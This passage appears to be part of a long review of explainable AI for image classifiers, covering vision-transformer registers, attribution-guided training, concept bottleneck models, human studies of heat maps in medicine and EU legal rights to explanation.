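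Ordinary testing would probably have led to the same redesign, because filter size and step are obvious settings to vary and the error rate would have shown the gain. But at about 12 days of training per network, testing every combination of three filter sizes and three steps would have taken 108 days on one graphics card, so the pictures may have saved a lot of time. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) criticises visualisation as subjective, because the people who interpret the pictures usually invented the method. This criticism applies to the diagnosis here, but the lower error doesn't depend on interpretation.

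### Bright spots in the sky

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, worked badly with LOST, a program that locates objects using a network's internal features. DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, had worked well with it. They then drew the class token's attention over some photographs. DINO's maps followed the objects, while DINOv2's had isolated bright spots in plain areas of background.

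The spots belonged to tokens (the lists of numbers that represent the patches) with unusually large norms. A token's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so the norm of (3, 4) is 5. About 2% of the tokens had norms roughly ten times larger than those of the rest, and these tokens mostly represented patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

Darcet and colleagues then tested what these outliers contained. A simple model identified a patch's position from a normal token 41.7% of the time, but from an outlier only 22.8% of the time. A classifier given a single token from a photograph named the type of aircraft correctly 79.1% of the time with an outlier and 17.1% with a normal token. The outliers therefore held less information about their own patches than normal tokens did, but more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was reusing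 uninformative patches as storage space.

The researchers therefore added extra tokens, called registers, that the network could use for storage. Registers start with learned values instead of image content, pass through every layer and are dropped at the end. When the researchers trained networks with four registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches and the registers took over their role. This added less than 2% to the computation.

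| Network | ImageNet accuracy, without registers | ImageNet accuracy, with registers | Objects located by LOST, without registers | Objects located by LOST, with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3% | 84.8% | 35.3% | 55.4% |
| DeiT-III | 84.7% | 84.7% | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% | 78.1% | 38.8% | 37.1% |

Classification performance hardly changed. LOST's results improved greatly for two of the networks but became slightly worse for OpenCLIP, even though OpenCLIP's maps were cleaner. The original DINO still outperformed all of them, at 61.9%.

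This example shows more clearly than the redesigned filters how a visualisation can lead to a design change that testing alone would probably have missed. LOST's low score showed that something was wrong, but it gave no reason to try adding tokens with no image content. Researchers had already used similar memory tokens for translation, so somebody might have tried them on images for another reason.

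The original maps were ugly but accurate, since the class token did attend to those patches. Smoothing the maps to make them easier to read would have removed the clue. The cleaner maps are incomplete, because a map of the image can't show attention to the registers, which contain a lot of information about the whole image.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid retraining. In one OpenCLIP network, they traced the outliers to fewer than ten neurons. They added an empty token, copied each neuron's highest activation to it and set that neuron to zero everywhere else, which moved the outliers to the new token. When they did the same with DINOv2, its score for dividing images into labelled regions rose from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers. Setting the neurons to zero in OpenCLIP without adding a token reduced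 accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, which supports the idea that the network needs this storage.

The cause of the outliers is less settled. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the original findings for the largest DINOv2 network. It also found outliers in some small networks of other kinds, whereas Darcet and colleagues had found them only in the larger versions of DINOv2. In another version of DINOv2, bright spots in the attention map did not correspond to large norms. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) attributes the outliers to "lazy aggregation", in which the network uses irrelevant background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image. The paper argues that this happens partly because training supervises the network only coarsely.

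Designers have adopted registers. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default, though it attributes its cleaner maps to the combination of registers and a new way of representing position. DINOv3 builds on the version of DINOv2 with registers, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025). Registers evidently didn't stop the network from representing local detail less well as training went on, since DINOv3 also adds a loss that keeps the relations between patches close to those from an earlier stage.

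### Guided Zoom

*Guided Zoom* uses attribution maps to revise a classifier's answers without a person having to look at the maps. Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018) developed the method, with some funding from DARPA, to distinguish classes that look very similar, such as breeds of dog. Their original network's first guess was the right breed 86.9% of the time, but its top five guesses included the right breed 98.9% of the time. Choosing better among those five could therefore correct most of its mistakes.

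The method compares the evidence for each guess with the evidence behind correct answers in training:

1. For each training photograph that the network classifies correctly, compute an attribution map and cut out a square of 150 by 150 pixels around its brightest point.
2. Black out the middle of that area and repeat, up to twice, as long as the network still gives the right answer. For a bird, this might produce the head, then the tail, then a wing.
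3. Train a second network to recognise the class from these crops.
4. For a new photograph, make three crops for each of the original network's top guesses and run them through the second network.
5. Combine the results and choose the class with the highest total.

The total for class *c* is

S(c) = 0.4p(c) + 0.3e₀(c) + 0.2e₁(c) + 0.1e₂(c)

where *p* is the original network's probability and e₀, e₁ and e₂ are the second network's probabilities for the three crops. Suppose the original network gives 50% to one bird and 40% to another. If the crops for the first bird score 30%, 20% and 20%, its total is 0.35. If the crops for the second score 70%, 60% and 50%, its total is 0.54, and the answer changes to the second bird.

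Turek reports that accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Bargal and colleagues give slightly higher final figures for dogs (88.4%) and aircraft (89.1%). By Turek's figures, the method removed between 11% and 15% of the errors. The gain was smaller for a stronger network that already used several parts of a bird. Its accuracy rose from 86.5% to 87.7% when the method considered the network's top five predictions.

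It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the explanations. A second network trained on close-ups might help even if a program chose them more simply, and Bargal and colleagues don't report a comparison with random or central crops. Another network, which learned where to zoom during training and didn't use post hoc maps, scored 85.3% on birds, while Guided Zoom scored 85.0% with the top three guesses and 85.4% with the top five. A developer might therefore have found a similar improvement just by experimenting with close-ups.

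Turek also says the method confirms that the classifier is looking in the correct locations. That is too strong, because the method only checks whether the evidence resembles the evidence used in training. With the boat classifier, many training crops would show the agency's watermark, so the second network would learn to associate the watermark with boats and would then support the original network's mistake.

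### Penalising the wrong reasons

Developers can instead use explanations during training to keep a network from relying on a feature that they know to be wrong. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty for large gradients in forbidden parts of the image. For one photograph, the loss is

L = −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log ŷₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and ŷₖ is the network's probability for label *k*. In the second term, A_d is 1 if pixel *d* is forbidden and 0 if it isn't, so only forbidden pixels add to the term. If the gradient at a forbidden pixel is 2, that pixel adds 4λ₁ to the loss, and halving the gradient reduces this to λ₁. The third term keeps the weights θ small.

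Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a random corner of each training image, with a shade that depended on the digit (180 for a 3, 80 for a 7). In the test images, the shades were random. An ordinary network got 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same design on digits without squares. Gradients and LIME both showed that the network was using the squares. When the researchers marked the squares as forbidden, test accuracy returned to the normal level.

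If the test images had contained the same squares, the network would have scored very well and ordinary testing could not have found the problem. For the same reason, a developer can't use such a test to choose λ₁. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the first two terms are about equal. If λ₁ is far too large, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

Once a developer knows about a watermark, painting over that corner of every training photograph might work as well as penalising the network for using it. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because people may mark the wrong pixels, and a penalty discourages the network from using those pixels without deleting them. This matters more when the marked area overlaps the object than when it is an empty corner.

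The penalty also requires someone to mark the forbidden pixels, though not always in every image. In a simpler experiment with tiny coloured images, 50 marked examples, or 0.2% of the data, were enough if every training batch included them. When nobody knows what to forbid, a program can train one network, forbid the pixels where its gradients are largest, then train another and repeat the process. On the digits, the second network no longer depended on the squares, but some later networks started using them again. A person still has to decide which network relies on the most suitable features.

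These experiments used small networks and simple images. The two-patch model also showed that a low gradient doesn't prove that a network ignores a feature, so a developer should still test the network with the watermark removed.

For *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations*, Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues (2023) removed the whole background from their training photographs. The visualisations became much easier to recognise, with cats' ears and eyes in place of noise. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 94.81% to 83.55% when the training backgrounds were replaced with black, and to 78.95% when they were replaced with random noise. When half of the training photographs were left unaltered, accuracy was 88.84%, still with more than twice as many errors as when all were unaltered. Overall accuracy improved only on the training images, although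 Nielsen and colleagues write that it improved without this qualification.

Some of the loss may have occurred because the networks had seen few or no normal backgrounds. Backgrounds are also often useful evidence, so a network that ignores them should do worse on test photographs with typical ones. Photographs with misleading backgrounds would have been a better test of whether the new training helped.

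### Removing a feature after training

A company may not want to retrain a large network because of one watermark. If a developer has found a direction *v* in a layer that represents the watermark, for instance with TCAV, she can remove that direction from the layer's activations *a*:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

This assumes that *v* has a length of 1. With a = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the product a · v is 2, so a′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the direction of *v*. The later layers no longer receive that signal, but they may receive unfamiliar activations, such as a negative number from a unit that normally outputs only positive ones. The network may also represent the watermark in other directions, so she needs to test the edited network on images with and without watermarks.

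Jiang and colleagues used their edit to block typographic attacks, in which writing on an object misleads a model about what the object is. Because outlier tokens lose the content of their own patches, they moved the outliers onto the patches that contained the writing. This improved robustness to the attacks by 43% without any retraining. The method requires a developer to know where the misleading text is, which is easier in a test than in normal use. Accuracy dropped when they set the same neurons to zero, so anyone who edits a network risks removing activations that look like a defect but that the network needs.

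### Building a readable image model

Rudin prefers to start with a model that people can read rather than keep repairing one they can't. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case for high-stakes decisions, where even one mistake may be unacceptable. It points out that the field developed around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and sorting images on the internet, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, the lack of an accurate interpretable model for a task is weak evidence that nobody could build one. This is a reasonable objection to DARPA's assumption that accuracy and explainability trade off.

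One of the designs Rudin favours for images is the prototype network. It compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs, called prototypes, and adds up the similarities to score each label. For "boat", the prototypes might include a hull and a mast. If one of them was the corner with the watermark, a developer could find it in the list and delete it before anyone used the model. A heat map would show the problem for only one photograph at a time. But the network compares activations, not what a person sees, so a match between two hulls doesn't show whether their shape or their colour mattered.

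A concept bottleneck model uses named properties instead. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes the design as

ŷ = f(g(x))

where *g* estimates concepts from the image *x*, and *f* predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In a knee X-ray, *g* might look for bone spurs, and *f* would use the result to estimate the severity of arthritis. Suppose *f* computes a severity of 1 + 2 × (bone spurs). If *g* outputs 0.2 for bone spurs, the severity is 1.4. A radiologist who can see the spurs can change the 0.2 to 1, and the estimate rises to 3. An attribution map doesn't offer any comparable way to correct the model.

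*Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that these models had comparable errors overall to standard networks, which supports Rudin. But standard networks that also learned to predict the concepts, without having to base their answers on them, made fewer errors still, so the bottleneck made the models somewhat less accurate than another use of the same labels. The labels are also expensive, because every training image needs them for its concepts as well as for its class. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) calls this requirement one of the main limitations of the method.

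A more serious problem is leakage, in which concepts can carry hidden information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines each concept label as 0 or 1, but the network's estimates usually lie in between. A boat classifier could output 0.90 for "hull" when there is no watermark and 0.99 when there is one. If *f* predicts "boat" only above 0.95, the answer depends entirely on the watermark, though anyone who reads the concepts sees a hull in both cases.

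Training *f* and *g* together makes this possible, because *g* can lower the loss by passing on anything that helps *f*. If *f* learns from the true 0 or 1 labels instead, it cannot learn such a code. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports comparable error for this version too, so leakage probably doesn't account for all of the accuracy, although an overall comparison can hide a drop in accuracy on a particular task. A developer can also round the concepts to 0 or 1 and check how far accuracy falls.

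Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used post hoc methods to check which parts of an image the concepts depended on, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. This finding is subject to the weaknesses of those methods, but it is a good reason not to trust a concept just because it has a sensible name. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the design itself has a gap, because training teaches the model to predict each concept from one internal number but doesn't prevent that number from containing other information. The paper proposes a "minimal" model that also learns to predict the number from the concept, which should leave less room for other information.

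Some developers now build interpretable classifiers on top of large pretrained networks. *DINO-QPM* (2026) does this with DINOv2 and reports a significant benefit from registers, a change originally prompted by odd spots on attention maps. The classifier still depends on features from a network that nobody can read directly, so a watermark could influence its answers through a feature that appears to represent something else.

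## What users and the public learn from explanations

Users and the public usually can't check an explanation themselves, so someone has to test explanations on people, which most researchers in the field don't do.

### How often researchers run the test

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "explainable AI", "interpretable machine learning" or "XAI". They found 18,254 papers, of which only 253 also contained a phrase like "human experiment", "user feedback" or "end-user evaluation". Three people scored each of the 253 and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254. A later news item from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where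 the researchers work, gives the number as 126, which is also 0.7%.

The true share is probably a good deal higher. The second search didn't include "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment, and nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so 128 is a minimum. Judging by their titles and abstracts, the search would have missed all four main experiments described below. Three don't use the required terms for explainable AI, and the fourth, with radiologists, has none of the listed phrases for human testing.

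The percentage also depends on which papers are counted. A paper that uses an existing attribution method to find out which measurements predict a disease may mention XAI in its abstract without claiming to have made anything easier to understand. Suh and colleagues accept that some such papers don't need a user study, but think they are few. Dividing by the 237 papers instead gives 54%, which is misleadingly high because the search had selected those papers for mentioning people.

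They argue that even if their search was wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would include a human test. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which only one in five had evaluated a method with users. That higher figure seems a better estimate, because the review didn't rely on searching abstracts for a few phrases.

The tests are often poor. Of the 128 papers, 13 don't report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many just asked people whether they found the output explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse alternative.

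Such questions also mix up three outcomes that researchers need to measure separately, because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A user may understand a model well enough to predict what it will do, trust it when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong, or make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

### Predicting what the model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, treat understanding as the ability to predict a model's answers to new images. They recruited 1,150 people online. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most conditions, heat maps from one of six attribution methods. Participants then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heat maps. Participants repeated this twice with new images. Hiding the maps during the test prevents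 a map that reveals the answer from getting a perfect score without teaching participants anything.

The researchers divided people's accuracy by the accuracy of a group that had never seen an explanation:

Utility = P(correct prediction after training with explanations) / P(correct prediction after training without them)

A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. Another group saw maps that marked visually striking parts of the image and did not depend on the classifier. This tested whether any heat map would help, perhaps by making people pay more attention.

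In the first scenario, a classifier told huskies from wolves mainly by the background. After the third round of training, participants trained without explanations correctly predicted its answers 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those trained with Grad-CAM, a utility of 1.34. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly, but the maps unrelated to the classifier didn't. The classifier misclassified half of the images shown, so participants couldn't do well just by recognising the animal.

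The second scenario used leaves from two plant families that a lay person can't easily tell apart. The plain gradient, which had helped little with the huskies, was now among the best methods. After the first round, people who saw its maps reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people without maps. By the third round the gap had shrunk to about four percentage points, because people without maps had learned most of the pattern from the examples alone.

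In the third scenario, a standard ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped people predict its answers. This is the most worrying of the three results, because people look for an explanation when a generally good model makes mistakes they don't understand.

Colin and colleagues looked for the reason. A method's deletion score, the usual measure of faithfulness, didn't predict how useful it was, and if anything the more faithful methods helped slightly less. The complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure either. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the participant still doesn't know whether the classifier uses their length, colour or shape. This fits the complaint that heat maps show where the evidence is without showing what it is. However,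 the finding rests on only six methods in three scenarios, which also differed in other ways. The faithfulness result also depends partly on deletion scores, which have their own problems, so it doesn't show that unfaithful maps are fine for users.

Fel and colleagues later used images of huskies and foxes to test CRAFT, which tries to show what evidence a model uses. It beat Grad-CAM on the huskies but didn't help with the foxes either.

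### Eight people and a collapsed lung

One of DARPA's better-known user studies involved people much closer to the intended users. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, worked with a network called AlbuNet that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Their explanations combined heat maps with examples selected by Bayesian teaching. This method looks for a small set of training images, *D*, from which a learner would infer the network's answer, Θ:

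P(choose D | Θ) = P(learner infers Θ | D) × P(D) / (the same product added up over all possible sets)

Suppose there are three equally likely sets, from which a learner would infer the right answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The method then chooses them with probabilities of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. For each X-ray, the program tried 10,000 random sets of four images, each with one true positive, one true negative, one false positive and one false negative. It picked a set from which the learner was almost certain to reach AlbuNet's answer.

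The "learner" in this calculation is a program that already has AlbuNet's estimate for every pixel and only has to learn how to turn those estimates into a yes or no. A radiologist knows much less about the network and much more about lungs, so a set that is good for the program isn't necessarily good for the radiologist.

Seven radiology residents and one medical student took part. On average, they correctly predicted AlbuNet's answer for six out of eight X-rays, where guessing would give four. Turek presented this to the US National Academies as evidence that radiologists could predict the algorithm more effectively than the condition. But the comparison is uneven, because participants diagnosed each patient before they had any help, whereas they saw AlbuNet's heat map for the same X-ray before predicting its answer. The map showed the pixel estimates from which the network computes its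 answer, so a large bright patch nearly reveals that answer. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding their maps.

There was also no group without explanations. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, an earlier study of ordinary photographs by the same researchers, found that people without explanations tended to assume that the classifier would see what they saw, which is why such a group would have been useful. Folke and colleagues used statistics to allow for each participant's own diagnosis, and AlbuNet's answer still helped to explain the predictions, so the participants weren't only projecting. Nobody can say how much of the rest came from the examples, the leaked answer or practice.

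### Trusting the right answers

Folke and colleagues also measured trust by asking whether participants would certify AlbuNet for X-rays like the one in front of them. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right (72%) and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong (39%). DARPA wanted this pattern, but it doesn't show that the explanations produced it. A radiologist who can recognise a collapsed lung will tend to certify a network when it agrees with her, and agreement was the main reason for these decisions. Participants gave it as a reason in 16 of the 25 cases where they wrongly certified AlbuNet. The carefully chosen examples made no reliable difference compared with a heat map alone.

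A larger experiment, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), is less encouraging. The Princeton researchers ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, comparing Grad-CAM with three interpretable models. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image. ProtoPNet is a prototype network of the kind Rudin favours, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The images were of birds that most people can't identify, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

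In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one.

| Method | Correct predictions that people accepted | Wrong predictions that people accepted | Right choice out of four, when the model was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
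| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions. With Grad-CAM, they accepted a wrong answer almost as often as a right one. Grad-CAM looks much better in the last column, but when the classifier was wrong and the correct species was among the alternatives, people found it just 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The maps helped people confirm a correct answer but were nearly useless for replacing a wrong one. This fits poorly with Turek's summary of DARPA's studies, in which explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, though DARPA's tasks were different.

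People accepted fewer wrong answers with each of the three interpretable models than with Grad-CAM, and fewest with ProtoPNet, which gives Rudin some support. But all three did worse than Grad-CAM when people had to choose among four predictions. One reason may be that the models' similarity scores didn't match people's judgements of what looks alike. The correlation between participants' similarity ratings and ProtoTree's was only 0.06. If a model matches a wing to a prototype and the user can't see the resemblance, the explanation shows the match but doesn't help the user understand it.

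*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the comparison was unfair to these models. HIVE's designers hid the activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, which isn't how many such models reach an answer. They also asked people for finely graded ratings of vague qualities, which people can judge very differently. Colin and colleagues also object that HIVE simplified the more complicated explanations. ProtoTree's full tree has 511 decision points, and participants had to deal with only the last two. These are good reasons not to use the table as a ranking of methods. The objection about simplification doesn't help the case for the complicated models, though, since people would hardly have done better with all 511 decision points.

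Kim and colleagues also asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants would switch to it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk ones such as driving. At least in a questionnaire, people were willing to give up a lot of accuracy for explanations that had just not helped them spot mistakes. Popularity with users is therefore a bad reason to add heat maps to a product.

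### Making better decisions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best test of whether explanations protect professionals from a faulty model. The researchers randomised 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI advice and six came with it. In three of those six, the advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants saw explanations along with the advice.

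In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe explanations given as heat maps over the X-ray. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its map highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. The maps showed the fault, so a clinician who understood them could have discounted the advice.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
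|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians in the study were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A biased model lowered their accuracy by about eleven points, far more than a normal model raised it, and explanations recovered only about two of those points. That recovery wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better), so a moderate benefit is still possible. But even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

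The maps failed because the model's error was hard to recognise in them. The engineer in the boat example would see that a bright patch over an empty corner indicated a problem, but a bright patch over part of the chest in an X-ray of a patient who may have pneumonia looks like a reason to believe the model. To notice the problem, the clinician has to realise that the patch marks bone and that the model is using the bone to estimate age. Jabbour and colleagues point out that US regulatory guidance has called for explanations as a way to mitigate models' errors, and their results are a strong argument against relying on heat maps for this.

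Other experiments have found that explanations do help. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) reports two experiments on inspecting images, one in manufacturing and one in medicine. In the medical one, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 real chest X-rays, of which only seven contained any. Someone who answered "no lesion" every time would have been right on 86% of the images, so scoring a task like this requires counting missed lesions separately from false alarms. Small lesions are easy to overlook, and a heat map that draws the eye to one can be useful even if it reveals nothing about how the model works. Results differ widely between studies, perhaps because a heat map can direct people to the right place when the model is right but still fail to alert them when it is wrong.

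In the most recent overview, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) started with 9,305 records and found 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images. Only eight studies had a low risk of bias. The reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, which would include the one by Folke and colleagues. They concede that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but a result from eight people needs repeating before a hospital acts on it.

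Across 51 studies, Ud Din and colleagues find that heat maps more often improved clinicians' opinion of a system than their decisions. In one study they describe, neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's advice and 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps accompanied the advice, so most of the benefit came from the advice. In several studies, explanations based on examples or concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. These methods merit further study, but there are too few sound studies to justify preferring them yet.

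A simpler remedy may be to tell people how often the AI is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified images of invented tissue samples with advice from a biased AI. Warnings made them less likely to pick up its bias. The setting was artificial and the participants had no medical knowledge to draw on, so it would be worth testing such a warning against the heat map in a study like Jabbour's.

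### Pictures for the public

Most people never use a diagnostic model, and they learn about explanations of image models from pictures. The most famous are the DeepDream images that Google engineers published in June 2015, which show clouds with dogs' heads growing out of them and landscapes full of eyes and pagodas. These images gave many people their first idea that a network builds up an image from learned patterns.

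In the same post, the engineers generated images for single labels, starting from noise. Their pictures of dumbbells all included part of a muscular arm, presumably because the training photographs usually showed somebody lifting the weight. A lay reader can see from this, without any mathematics, that a network may learn something other than what its label means, which is probably the best lesson the public could have taken from DeepDream.

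DeepDream turns clouds into dogs because it exaggerates the network's faint responses, and around 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are breeds of dog. People can easily misread the images as evidence that the network sees dogs in clouds, or even that it has an imagination, as the name implies. The same network might have labelled the original cloud sensibly.

Interactive articles give readers more control. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's article on feature visualisation and the later one on activation atlases both appeared in *Distill*, an online journal. Readers of the second can move around an atlas, switch layers and pick out a single class. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes two delays that make interactive tools hard to use. The program takes time to respond, and the user takes time to understand the response and decide what to try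 next. Computing the pictures in advance nearly eliminates the first delay but does less to reduce the second. For example, a reader who sees what looks like a baseball's stitching near a shark may not know whether it means anything or is a coincidence. The atlas researchers settled the question by pasting a baseball into photographs, which a reader can't do with a finished picture.

Sankaran also compares explanations with charts. A good explanation should let people see more of the model, as a good chart lets them see more of the data. By that standard, a beautiful atlas may be a poor explanation, and readers cannot tell whether it is.

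The website for CRAFT lets anyone browse the concepts behind a classifier's labels. Brown University gives the examples of the tench, which is associated with an angler's face, and the soccer ball, for which the main concept is the presence of players on the field. Such examples are a good lesson in spurious features, and visitors can look for others themselves. But a visitor who sees a man's face listed under "tench" might wrongly conclude that the network would take him for a fish. Thomas Serre, one of the developers, adds that it can still tell the two apart. Visitors also can't tell from the list of concepts how the network would label a photograph of a ball on an empty lawn, and would need to upload one to find out.

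Brown's account doesn't measure what visitors learn. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with paid lay participants, such as Borowski's, in which people learned less from synthetic images than from ordinary photographs. Those participants had a task and several examples to study, so they may well have learned more than someone who scrolls past a DeepDream picture.

A researcher could easily test what people learn from browsing a classifier's concepts. One group could browse the concepts for "soccer ball" while another sees a few ordinary photographs with the classifier's answers. Both groups would then predict its answers for balls with and without players. Colin and colleagues spent about $50 to test one method in one scenario. At no extra cost, the study could also ask whether browsing the concepts led people to think that networks have imaginations.

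### What the law gives an affected person

European law gives people a right to some explanation of certain decisions. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious consequences can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what explanation people are entitled to when a decision about them is automated (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that telling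 her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision significantly affects their health, safety or fundamental rights and an organisation based it on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in education, employment, credit and policing. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions may not. However, it excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are part of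 a regulated product, such as many medical devices, so a patient generally couldn't use it to ask about an X-ray classifier.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties for the high-risk systems that the article covers to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). Because the right applies only to these systems, it may have little practical effect before then.

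Suppose a university monitors an online exam through students' webcams. A classifier labels one frame of a student's video "phone", and the university automatically cancels her result. She asks for an explanation and gets the frame with a heat map over her left hand.

A heat map alone is unlikely to satisfy the GDPR as the court reads it. The map shows the student where the evidence was, but not what the classifier identified as a phone, what confidence threshold it used, or why one frame was enough to cancel an exam. If the map is unfaithful, it doesn't even describe the procedure actually applied. It is even less likely to satisfy Article 86, because a map of one image contains nothing about the system's role in the university's decision. Neither law rules out heat maps, and one could usefully accompany a written explanation. But the clinicians in Jabbour's study, who had far more relevant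 training than the student, couldn't make good use of theirs.

A counterfactual would come closer to what the court described, and to the test that Doshi-Velez and the Berkman Klein group had proposed in 2017. The university could cover the object in the student's hand, run the classifier again and tell her that without the object it would not have reported a phone. *GANterfactual* develops a more elaborate method for chest X-rays, meant for people who don't know enough about X-rays to interpret a highlighted region. It uses the classifier to help train a generator, which alters the image so that the classifier's answer changes. For the student, such a program might turn the object in her hand into something the classifier accepts, such as a calculator. But a generator can also change other parts of the picture, so she would need to know that it hadn't. And if she was actually holding a calculator,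 she would learn more from the original frame and the words "the system classified this object as a phone" than from either kind of altered picture.
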